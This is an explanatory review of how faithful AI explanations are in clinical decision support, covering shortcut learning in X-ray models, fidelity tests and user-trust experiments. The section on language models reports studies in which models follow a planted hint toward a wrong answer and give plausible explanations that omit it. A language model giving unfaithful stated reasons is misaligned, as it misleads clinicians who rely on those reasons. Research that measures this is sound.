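# Explanation fidelity, model accuracy and clinician reliance in clinical decision support

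## What do explanation fidelity, model accuracy and calibrated reliance mean?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional patient-specific advice on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Some of these tools do one narrow job. For example, *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes one commercial product that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and another that draws boxes around suspected fractures on X-rays. Newer tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise records or suggest what else a patient's symptoms might mean. Many of these models compute their outputs using millions of adjustable numbers. Nobody can tell directly from those numbers why a model gave a particular output, so developers often add an explanation beside the advice.

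Explanation fidelity is how closely an explanation reflects what the model computed. Model accuracy is how often the model's advice is right. Calibrated reliance means that the clinician follows the advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. A tool can do well on one of these and badly on the others, and regulators could build a rule around any of them.

### The forms an explanation takes

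An explanation for an image is usually a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the picture said to have influenced the model. For laboratory values and other items in a patient's record, it is usually a feature attribution, a list or chart showing how much each input, such as the patient's age or a raised white cell count, is estimated to have contributed to the output. SHAP and LIME are two widely used methods for producing such lists. Other tools retrieve similar past cases, with their confirmed diagnoses, for the clinician to compare with the current one. A written explanation is a rationale in ordinary sentences, usually generated by a language model.

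### A model that reads the wrong part of the film

In an invented example, a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, 400 of them with a portable scanner that stamps a small marker in the corner of each image. Staff use this scanner for the sickest patients, so 300 of those 400 patients have pneumonia, compared with 50 of the other 600. A model trained on similar X-rays reports pneumonia if the marker is present and not otherwise, whatever the lungs look like. It is right on 850 X-rays (300 true alarms and 550 correct all-clears), so its accuracy, the share of cases in which its output is right, is 85%. At a second hospital with the same mix of patients, every scanner stamps the marker. The model reports pneumonia on every X-ray there and is right on 350 of 1,000.

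Researchers have encountered real versions of this model. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the films from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the films from those two places by hospital alone gave an area under the curve of 0.861. This figure is roughly the chance that a film with pneumonia ranks above a film without it, and guessing gives 0.5. Their pneumonia network scored 0.931 on new films from the same two places and 0.815 on films from Indiana. They trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and National Institutes of Health films. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place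 at the edge of the picture. A network can therefore detect the token, but the experiment did not show whether the pneumonia network used it.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, came closer to proof. They trained networks similar to the COVID-19 detectors published that year, and the networks' predictive performance fell by half on X-rays from outside sources. Saliency maps often highlighted the labels marking the left or right side of the body. When the researchers swapped those labels between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the label, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Those networks are old, but *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, a 2026 paper on chest X-ray models, still treats such shortcuts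 as a major concern.

An accuracy figure therefore describes how a model performs on a particular set of patients. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, likewise argue that for clinical AI in general, high accuracy on stored records does not establish that a tool is useful in diagnosis.

### Fidelity, plausibility and correctness

Explanation fidelity, also called faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Some computer scientists use "fidelity" more narrowly, for how often a simple stand-in model reproduces the decisions of the complex one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that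 an explanation can be plausible even when the model's answer is wrong. Explanation correctness is how far the clinical statements in an explanation are true of the patient. In a definition that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts, the researcher Camburu warns against confusing explanation correctness with fidelity. An explanation can give a sound argument for an answer without describing how the model reached it.

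Suppose a radiologist at the first hospital opens a film that carries the marker. A faithful saliency map colours the marker and leaves the lungs blank, so it looks broken to her. An unfaithful map looks right because it colours the base of the right lung, where she would have looked herself. A written explanation might likewise report "consolidation at the base of the right lung", meaning that the lung tissue there is filled with fluid instead of air. Some patients with the marker do have this consolidation, while others have clear lungs.

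| Explanation on the screen | Fidelity | Plausibility | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map coloured over the marker | High | Low | Makes no clinical claim |
| Sentence naming consolidation; the patient has it | None | High | True |
| Sentence naming consolidation; the lungs are clear | None | High, until she checks the film | False |

Asked to choose between the two maps, the radiologist would very likely pick the unfaithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out human judgement as a test of fidelity, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Researchers test fidelity on the model itself, for instance by altering an input and watching the output, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their labels. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that fidelity is a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so every method will fail on some input, and the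 useful question is how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of case.

They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who takes the stated reasons behind a prediction of reoffending to be the real ones. Written explanations can easily be plausible but unfaithful, because a text generator trained on human rationales learns to write convincing ones, with no guarantee that they describe how the model reached its prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same warning about current language models, whose persuasive explanations can hide a dependence on irrelevant patterns.

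Fidelity is also independent of accuracy. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two as "explanation accuracy" and "decision accuracy". In the invented hospital, the same faithful map, coloured over the marker, accompanies all 400 alarms, of which 300 are true and 100 false. The map is good evidence that the model is unsound, but it doesn't help the radiologist decide which of the 400 patients are ill.

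### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's stated attitude to a system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the advice: follow it, change an answer because of it, or override it. Only reliance directly affects the patient, and it may not match trust. One radiologist may rate the software six out of seven and still reread every film, while a colleague who rates it two may accept its answers at the end of a night shift because checking takes time.

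Calibrated reliance means avoiding both over-reliance, which is following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, is a common cause of over-reliance. Calibrated reliance is different from calibrated probabilities, which are a property of the model. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, about 80 in 100 of the patients to whom it gives an 80% chance of pneumonia have it.

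Following a model's advice more often helps only when the advice is right. Suppose a new explanation raises the rate at which radiologists follow the X-ray model from 80% to 90%, for right and wrong advice alike. For every 1,000 films, radiologists at the first hospital would then follow right advice 85 more times and wrong advice 15 more times. At the second hospital, the increases would be 35 and 65. Radiologists at both hospitals would be no better at telling right advice from wrong, though a questionnaire might well show that they trusted the model more. A useful measure of reliance therefore has to count right and wrong advice separately.

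### An early experiment

Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) tested this in a very small vignette study, an experiment in which clinicians judge written or recorded cases instead of treating patients. The group sizes in their paper, *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*, suggest that seven clinicians took part, although its description of the sample adds up to eight. They had 6.5 years' experience on average and no special knowledge of balance disorders. Each typed the details of dizzy patients into a prototype, which suggested a diagnosis with a percentage of certainty and a list of supporting facts. The clinician then accepted or rejected the diagnosis. Half of the eight suggestions were wrong.

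Four participants saw a full explanation listing the patient's history, symptoms and examination results, while three saw only the examination results. The researchers had made up the diagnoses and reasons in advance, without using a model, so the experiment varied how complete the explanation was but could not measure its fidelity.

| | Full list (4 clinicians) | Examination results only (3 clinicians) |
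|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Right advice rejected | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 |
| Right decisions in total | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |
| Clinicians whose trust rose | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

Bussone and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off. In their view, fuller explanations increased trust and led to over-reliance, while thinner ones led to "self-reliance", in which clinicians fall back on their own limited knowledge and reject good advice. The share of right decisions barely differed between the groups. The researchers ran no statistical tests, which was the right choice with these numbers. One clinician in each group accepted all eight suggestions, and those two made 8 of the 18 wrong acceptances, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to which clinicians were in each.

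The participants' remarks are more informative than the counts. One participant who had the full list said, "I guess this thing knows more than me." Another inferred that an algorithm had linked the patient's data to the latest research, but there was no algorithm. In the other group, a participant lost confidence because the system seemed to ignore the patient's history, which the clinician would have considered first. All three clinicians were judging plausibility, or how closely the system's reasoning resembled good medical reasoning.

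The percentages had little effect. Participants agreed with 21 of 26 suggestions that carried a high percentage and 18 of 26 that carried a low one. Ignoring the percentages did no harm, because the researchers had spread right and wrong diagnoses evenly across high and low ones. Four participants' remarks showed that they did not understand what the percentage meant.

### From explanation to override

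A rule that requires explanations as a safeguard against wrong advice depends on a chain of four assumptions:

1. The explanation reflects the model.
2. The clinician understands the explanation.
3. The clinician spots the flaw.
4. The clinician then overrides the advice.

Each of the four can fail while the others hold. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 41% of cases.

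An explanation can omit a cue that the model uses or point to one that it doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to depend on false cues, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of the hand, and compared them with models that did not depend on such cues. Feature attribution methods tended to point to a false cue even when the model did not use it. Phillips and colleagues make understanding a separate principle, which they call "meaningful", and note that a detailed explanation may describe the system accurately but be of little use to its audience. For example, our radiologist might mistake the coloured marker for a display fault.

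Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study in which 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for deployment. When nobody had told the participants which false cue to look for, none of the three kinds of explanation helped them detect it. The participants were not clinicians and the task was not medical, but the result qualifies DeGrave and colleagues' conclusion that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. DeGrave and colleagues found the side labels while looking for shortcuts, with thousands of films that they were free to edit, whereas a radiologist on a shift has one film and no particular reason to suspect the label.

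Even a clinician who has seen the flaw may override the software when it is right. If our radiologist dismissed every alarm that came with a coloured marker, she would be wrong on 300 of 400 films. The sensible response is to set the advice aside and read the lungs herself, but that takes the time the software was meant to save.

The three candidate standards relate to this chain in different ways. A fidelity standard tests whether the explanation reflects the model and assumes that the clinician does their part. An accuracy standard bypasses the chain. The developer shows that the advice is right often enough, and the clinician never needs to open the map. The invented model would fail this standard at the second hospital but might well pass it at the first. Testing on outside data does not fully solve this problem, because DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts carried over from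 one collection of films to the other.

Under a standard of measured reliance, testers give clinicians a mixture of right and wrong advice and count what they follow and what they override. These counts don't show how clinicians reached their decisions, so a radiologist who ignores the heat map and simply reads the film well would pass. A system that Jacovi and Goldberg invented as a warning would also pass. Its heat map colours random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with it, although the colouring has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

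## How is the fidelity of an explanation tested, and do clinical tools pass?

Most fidelity tests change the model's inputs and check whether its output responds as the explanation implies. The randomisation check instead changes the model and tests whether the explanation changes too.

### Removing inputs and keeping inputs

A hypothetical model uses 20 items from a patient's record to give a score between 0 and 1 for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It raises an alarm at 0.50 or above. One patient scores 0.80, and the feature attribution beside the score lists blood lactate and breathing rate as the main reasons.

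In the deletion test, the tester removes the inputs named in the explanation and measures how far the model's score falls. Here the score falls from 0.80 to 0.30. Removing any two inputs might have the same effect, so the tester also removes two picked at random, and the score falls only to 0.72. A drop of 0.50 against 0.08 is good evidence that the named inputs affected the model's score for this patient.

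The keep-only test works the other way round. The tester feeds the model just the named inputs, blanks the rest, and counts how often the output stays the same across n patients:

agreement = (1/n) × the number of cases where f(named inputs) = f(all inputs)

Here f is the model's output, either alarm or no alarm. If the output stays the same for 83 of 100 patients, agreement is 0.83. Researchers used this kind of check in a nine-condition experiment in 2019, which the next section describes.

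Agreement can be high even for a poor explanation when one output is much more common than the other. Suppose the model raises an alarm for only 10 patients in 100 and gives no alarm when most of the record is blank. An explanation that always named useless inputs would still score 0.90. The keep-only test therefore needs a random comparison as much as the deletion test does.

Deletion tests can also make a faithful explanation look poor. If high lactate and low blood pressure are each enough to trigger the alarm, removing only one won't stop it, even though the model uses both.

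The main flaw in both tests is that removing a feature creates records unlike any in the model's training data. The sepsis model needs some value for lactate, but no living patient has a lactate of zero, so entering zero may change the score simply because the record is unrealistic. Leaving the result blank may also change the score. Doctors mostly order the test for patients who look ill, so the model may have learned to treat a missing result as a sign of health.

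### How much the method of removal matters

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this problem on breast MRI. They used 1,022 scans from a public collection, each labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant, and kept 116 for testing. They compared seven ways of making a saliency map. For each map, they hid patches 5% at a time, starting with the most strongly highlighted, and recorded the model's confidence after every step. If the map is faithful, confidence falls early and the area under the confidence curve is small.

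They repeated the test with four ways of hiding a patch. Three paint over the patch with a fixed brightness, and the fourth, attention masking, removes it from the network's calculation. The table gives the area under the curve (lower is better) for two of the methods and for patches hidden in random order.

| How they hid each patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far darker than any real scan | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
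| White, far brighter than any real scan | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the same scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM is a popular method that marks the regions on which the score for one diagnosis most depends. When the test hid regions with black patches, Grad-CAM's ranking barely beat random order, and HiResCAM, a variant meant to be more faithful, did slightly worse than random. This is probably because unrealistically dark patches disrupt the model wherever they are placed. When the test used attention masking instead, both methods clearly beat random order. A developer could therefore present the same Grad-CAM maps as nearly worthless or fairly faithful, depending on how the test hides regions, which few clinicians would think to ask about.

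Scores also depended on whether a map explained one diagnosis or all three together. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three diagnoses, the attention-masking figure rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. A map's appearance was a poor guide to its score. Most single-diagnosis methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their scores differed widely. The classifier was right on only 57% of test scans, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate models.

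### Scrambling the model

In the randomisation check, the tester replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, which makes the sepsis score meaningless, and generates the explanation again. If the explanation still lists lactate and breathing rate, it cannot be reflecting what the model learned. The explanation method may simply list the most abnormal results. An advantage of this check is that it does not change the patient's data.

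*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* reports an unusually clear failure by an explanation method named LeGrad. When the researchers scrambled only the last block of each network, the predicted class changed in between a third and two thirds of the images, but LeGrad's maps hardly changed, with correlations above 0.93 between old and new. LeGrad failed only in part, because its maps did change once the researchers had scrambled the whole network. Other maps passed, but the paper calls a pass "a weak guarantee" because it shows only that the map depends on the trained model in some way.

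Audits on human X-rays have combined this check with others. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods on two public chest X-ray datasets. They concluded that saliency maps need more scrutiny in medical imaging, and that developers who want to show where an abnormality lies should train a model to detect or outline it. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) found that no method tested on arm and shoulder X-rays met all four of its criteria: localisation, sensitivity to scrambled weights, repeatability and reproducibility.

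These audits used research models, so they are only indirect evidence about products on sale. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested a commercial prototype, which is closer to such a product. They altered chest X-rays so that the prototype's area under the curve fell by 8.6% while its saliency map stayed the same. A radiologist would therefore have seen no change in the map when the predictions became less accurate. Experts trying to identify the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time. But the researchers designed the alterations to cause this failure, and ordinary variation between scanners may not have the same effect.

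### Why matching a radiologist's outline is not enough

Much of the published evidence on saliency maps comes from comparing them with radiologists' outlines. This comparison measures localisation and, indirectly, plausibility. In the hypothetical hospital from the previous section, a faithful map would highlight the scanner's marker and score zero against an outline of the pneumonia.

The best-known comparison is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). It covered seven methods and, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, ten common conditions. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven fell short of the human benchmark, as summarized in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*. Grad-CAM's shortfall was greatest for small abnormalities and those with complex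 shapes. A low score could mean that the map misrepresents the model or that the model really used another part of the film, and comparing the map with the outlines cannot show which.

*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* treats localisation as explanation. A radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional network and judged that 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan and none highlighted the core of the lesion. The paper reports that its own transformer's attention maps did better, and describes this in a heading as better explainability. Poolpol and colleagues later ran deletion tests on a model of the same design. Its last-layer attention maps scored 0.407 with attention masking, against 0.512 for random order (lower is better), so the maps carry some information about what the model used, which the localisation assessment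 had not tested.

### Testing a language model's stated reasons

A written explanation usually cites facts from the case, so researchers can delete a cited fact and ask the question again. Matton, Ness and colleagues did this in *Walk the Talk?* (2025) with 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. To avoid gaps in the text, they had a second language model rewrite each question to remove one fact and keep the rest the same. They collected 50 responses to each version.

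They then compared how far removing each fact shifted the model's answers with how often the explanations cited that fact. Their fidelity score is the correlation between the two. A score of 1 means explanations cite facts in line with their real influence, and 0 means there is no relation. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. With only 30 questions, the ranges are wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the ranking is uncertain.

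In one of the researchers' cases, a 19-year-old collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses food, and Claude is asked for the best long-term treatment. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, 0.32 on the researchers' scale, but the explanations never mentioned it, so a clinician who checked only the stated reasons would have missed it. The explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

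Those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers replaced those words with "REDACTED", one step at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

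The other 90% of steps may still have mattered, because exam cases often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and removing one leaves the others in place. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps gives a lower bound. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong, and take this as a further sign of unfaithful reasoning. That comparison is weak because ChatGPT answered 92 questions correctly, so its correction rate rests on the other eight. Average accuracy fell by one to five percentage points after the removals, depending on the model, which suggests that the quoted words were of some use.

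Their hint test is more convincing because it adds a cue instead of deleting one. The researchers appended a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. An explanation that omits what changed the answer is unfaithful. A mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter might have a similar effect in practice, although the researchers tested only blunt hints in exam questions.

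### Unstable answers can look like faithful reasons

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a larger deletion test with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of removals changed the answer, with a rate of 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

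Unstable answers would explain this result at least as well. Some answers change after almost any edit, and those answers are more often wrong. The same paper reports how often each model kept its answer when the wording changed but the clinical details were meant to stay the same. The right-hand column below is 100% minus that figure, which is how often the answer changed.

| Model | Answer changed after removal of a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording alone |
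|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a supposed reason for it. Some rewordings may have accidentally altered the meaning, since GPT-4o-mini wrote them. Even so, a changed answer is weak evidence that the model had relied on the removed concept. The paper's worked example also counts "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept whose removal changed the answer, but the syndrome was the model's own conclusion and does not appear in the case as printed. Bolla and colleagues say that their score measures how sensitive the output is to edits and does not reveal the model's internal workings. A fairer test would subtract how often harmless edits change the answer,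 as the deletion test on the sepsis score subtracts the effect of random inputs.

Other researchers edit the model's written reasoning and check whether the answer follows the edit. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) warns that deference can confound this test in medical models that read both images and text. A model may follow whatever reasoning it is given, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean that its own reasoning normally determines its answers.

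These tests are unsettled, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in evaluating clinical reasoning. The review argues for scoring faithfulness separately from completeness and correctness.

### A framework from FDA scientists

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, have proposed a common procedure for medical imaging. All four authors work at the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, the part of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that regulates medical devices. They state that the article gives their own views and not the agency's policy, so no manufacturer has to follow it. They propose that each product come with a scorecard on four criteria, assessed in this order:

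1. Consistency: similar images produce similar explanations.
2. Plausibility: the explanation matches what experts have marked.
3. Fidelity: the explanation reflects the model. Suggested tests include deletion, randomisation, and a trial of the explanation method on a simple model whose workings are already known.
4. Usefulness: clinicians do the task better or faster with the explanation than without it.

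The first three can be tested with stored data alone. Testing usefulness requires a study with medical professionals, and the order of the tests is meant to spare them from assessing poor explanations.

The worked case uses 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of them with a single lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the radiation dose without harming anyone. They compared two heat-map methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, on a lesion detector. Both methods' maps shifted when the researchers changed the dose or rotated the image, even though the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM's maps matched the lesions better and scored higher on fidelity. No clinicians took part, so the researchers did not test whether the maps are useful in practice.

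Lago and colleagues set no pass marks in the framework, leaving them to be defined and justified for each task and type of image. A manufacturer could therefore complete the scorecard without showing that its explanations are faithful enough. The framework is also unclear in places about what counts as fidelity. In one illustration, the researchers removed the most highlighted region and the prediction stayed the same, but the heat map changed a great deal. They read this as a sign of higher fidelity. By the logic of the deletion test, it suggests lower fidelity, because removing the region that the map marked as most important did not change the prediction.

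Lago and colleagues say that plausibility and fidelity need independent evaluation, yet they also require an explanation to pass on plausibility before any clinician assesses it. The faithful map of the scanner's marker would fail at that step, so no radiologist would assess the one explanation that could have revealed the fault.

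## When an experiment varies both fidelity and accuracy, which one moves users more?

An experiment can compare the effects of accuracy and fidelity only if it varies them separately, giving some people faithful explanations from a poor model and others useless explanations from a good one. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) did this in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, with members of the public judging tweets. They concluded that accuracy affects trust more than explanations do, but their evidence depends heavily on a model that was wrong 97% of the time. In a comparison of the two models that a company might conceivably have sold, accuracy and fidelity had effects of roughly similar size.

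### Nine versions of a tweet filter

Participants imagined that they ran the social media accounts of a youth television channel and had to pick out offensive tweets. They first judged 15 tweets alone, then 15 "very similar" tweets with a model's verdict beside each one. The second set was in fact identical to the first, so the researchers could count how often people changed an answer after seeing the verdict. Papenmeier's (2019) master's thesis on the same experiment, *Trust in automated decision making*, gives these counts in full.

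The researchers recruited 327 people through two online platforms, and 286 of them gave valid data (the group sizes in the thesis add up to 287). Each person used one of nine versions of the filter, which combined three models with three kinds of display. Each version had 30 to 38 people.

The most accurate model was a neural network that classified 97% of test tweets correctly. The middle one, at 76%, added up a weight for each word. The researchers deliberately made it less accurate by rounding every weight to +1 or −1, so a filler word could count as much as a swear word. The least accurate model, at 3%, was the same kind of network as the best one but was trained on reversed labels.

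Every participant saw the model's prediction. One display also coloured four words that had driven the prediction, another coloured four random words, and the third coloured none.

The researchers checked fidelity by running the keep-only test from the previous section on the four coloured words. Given only the faithful words, the best, middle and worst models repeated their original verdicts for 98%, 100% and 97% of tweets. Given only the random words, they did so for 74%, 77% and 72%, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

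The random words were less faithful but still informative, because tweets averaged 14 or 15 words and four random ones often included a word that mattered. In one of the ten sets of tweets, random words reproduced 93% of the best model's verdicts, and a few people in the "random" group saw that set. The middling model's perfect score also overstates how faithful its explanations were. The researchers chose its faithful words only from those that pushed towards the verdict, so the words were almost certain to reproduce it, even though the display left out every word that pushed the other way.

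### What participants said

After the second round, participants filled in a trust questionnaire with 19 items, each rated from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

| Model accuracy | Faithful words | Random words | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Because comparing many pairs of groups will turn up some differences by chance, Papenmeier and colleagues divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by nine, to about 0.0056. They report that random words significantly lowered trust in the 76% model, while faithful words did not. The display made no difference to trust in the 3% model.

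They also report that both kinds of highlight lowered trust in the 97% model, but this result is shakier. A simpler test than theirs, a t-test based on the averages and spreads in the thesis, gives p-values of about 0.008 for faithful words and 0.012 for random ones. Both are above the 0.0056 threshold, while the p-value for the drop at 76% accuracy is about 0.001. That threshold is 0.05 divided by nine, which is lenient because nine groups make 36 possible pairs. Dividing by 36 would leave even the drop at 76% borderline.

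Averaged over the three displays, trust was 2.8 for the best model, 2.5 for the middle one and 2.0 for the worst. Trust fell by 0.8 from the best model to the worst but differed by no more than about 0.4 between any two displays of the same model, which is the main support for the claim that accuracy matters more than fidelity.

Nearly two thirds of that fall comes from the 3% model, which resembles no clinical product, because a developer who found that a yes-or-no tool was wrong 97% of the time would reverse its answers. The other two models differ in average trust by only 0.3. Replacing random words with faithful ones raised trust in the 76% model by 0.4 and made no difference to trust in the 97% model. When both models showed faithful words, their trust scores were almost the same, at 2.68 and 2.63. In the accuracy range of real products, neither fidelity nor accuracy clearly affects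 trust more.

Participants also rated how well they understood the model's decisions, its reasons and the factors behind them. For the 97% model, people who had seen no highlights, and so had been shown none of its reasons, gave an average of 4.1 out of 5, slightly more than the 3.9 from people who had seen faithful highlights. Ratings of predictability didn't match how predictable the models were either. Participants rated the reversed network about a point lower than the 97% model, although the two are equally predictable, since a user can assume the opposite of the reversed network's output.

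### What participants did

Papenmeier and colleagues also measured how often people changed a correct answer to match the model's wrong one. With the 97%-accurate model, the rate was 0.36 with faithful highlights, 0.17 with random highlights and 0.06 with no highlights. The group without highlights switched least often even though it had reported the most trust. The researchers suggest that people followed the explanations without much thought while sorting tweets and reflected only when answering the questionnaire.

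These rates are based on very few decisions. The 97% model made at most one mistake in each set of 15 tweets, and 42 of its 96 users saw no mistakes. A mistake could mislead users only if they had first judged that tweet correctly. Users switched their answers in 4 of 11 such cases with faithful words, 2 of 12 with random words and 1 of 17 with no highlights.

The paper calls the difference between highlighting faithful words and highlighting none significant, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for 4 out of 11 against 1 out of 17, before any correction for multiple tests. Papenmeier urges caution about these results in the thesis.

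The thesis also includes enough figures to calculate how people responded to correct advice. The last column below counts every change of answer, including changes away from the model's verdict.

| Model accuracy | Highlights | Right answers changed to match wrong advice | Wrong answers changed to match right advice | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 4 of 11 | 32 of 105 | +22 |
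| 97% | Random | 2 of 12 | 22 of 104 | +9 |
| 97% | None | 1 of 17 | 31 of 98 | +22 |
| 76% | Faithful | 10 of 86 | 22 of 70 | +13 |
| 76% | Random | 9 of 84 | 17 of 80 | −1 |
| 76% | None | 7 of 76 | 20 of 67 | +12 |
| 3% | Faithful | 27 of 445 | 1 of 6 | −20 |
| 3% | Random | 23 of 334 | 1 of 4 | −12 |
| 3% | None | 31 of 337 | 2 of 6 | −25 |

For the two usable models, people shown faithful highlights gained about as much from the advice as people shown no highlights, while people shown random highlights gained much less. In the 76% group with random highlights, participants abandoned a right answer 12 times when the model had supported it, compared with twice in each of the other 76% groups. The random highlights may have made them doubt good advice. But the groups were small, so a few indecisive people could also have produced the difference.

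The 3% model influenced users more than the trust scores suggest. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that a bad classifier does not fool users, whatever explanation comes with it, but 48 of the 98 people who used this model changed at least one right answer to match its wrong one. Some of them might have changed their answers on a second reading anyway. The experiment can't show how many, because no group repeated the task without a model.

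By far the most common failure with the 97% model was under-reliance. Its users had 307 wrong answers that its advice would have corrected, and they kept 222 of them. They were right on 78% of tweets before the advice and 81% after it, but would have been right on 96% if they had always followed it. "Right" here means matching labels on which all annotators, at least three per tweet, had agreed. Offensiveness is partly a matter of taste, unlike whether a bone is fractured, so some participants may have had good reason to keep their own answer.

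### Accuracy as the user sees it

Nobody told the participants how accurate their model was. They could only compare its classifications with their own judgments, which were wrong on about a fifth of the tweets. The thesis figures show how the three models must have looked to them.

| | 97% model | 76% model | 3% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that matched the participant's first answer | 76% | 67% | 23% |
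| Average trust score | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Participants' answers right before advice | 78% | 79% | 79% |
| Participants' answers right after advice | 81% | 81% | 75% |

The best model was 21 percentage points more accurate than the middling one, but it agreed with users only 9 points more often. This probably explains why it earned only a little more trust and why its users ended up no more accurate. The same thing could happen in a clinic. If a doctor is right on 80% of difficult scans, a nearly perfect tool would contradict her on about one scan in five. Most of those contradictions would correct her mistakes, but she could not know that until a biopsy or a later scan confirmed the diagnosis.

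Clinicians usually have a published accuracy figure for a tool as well as their own experience of using it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach ran large randomised experiments with laypeople to separate the effects of the two. They varied the stated accuracy, measured on stored data, and the accuracy participants observed in use. Both affected trust, which they measured by questionnaire and by how often people revised a prediction to match the model's.

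This matters when a tool performs worse in a new place than in its tests, as the hypothetical pneumonia model did at the second hospital. Radiologists there might keep trusting the model because of its published accuracy until enough diagnoses had come back to show that the figure was too high.

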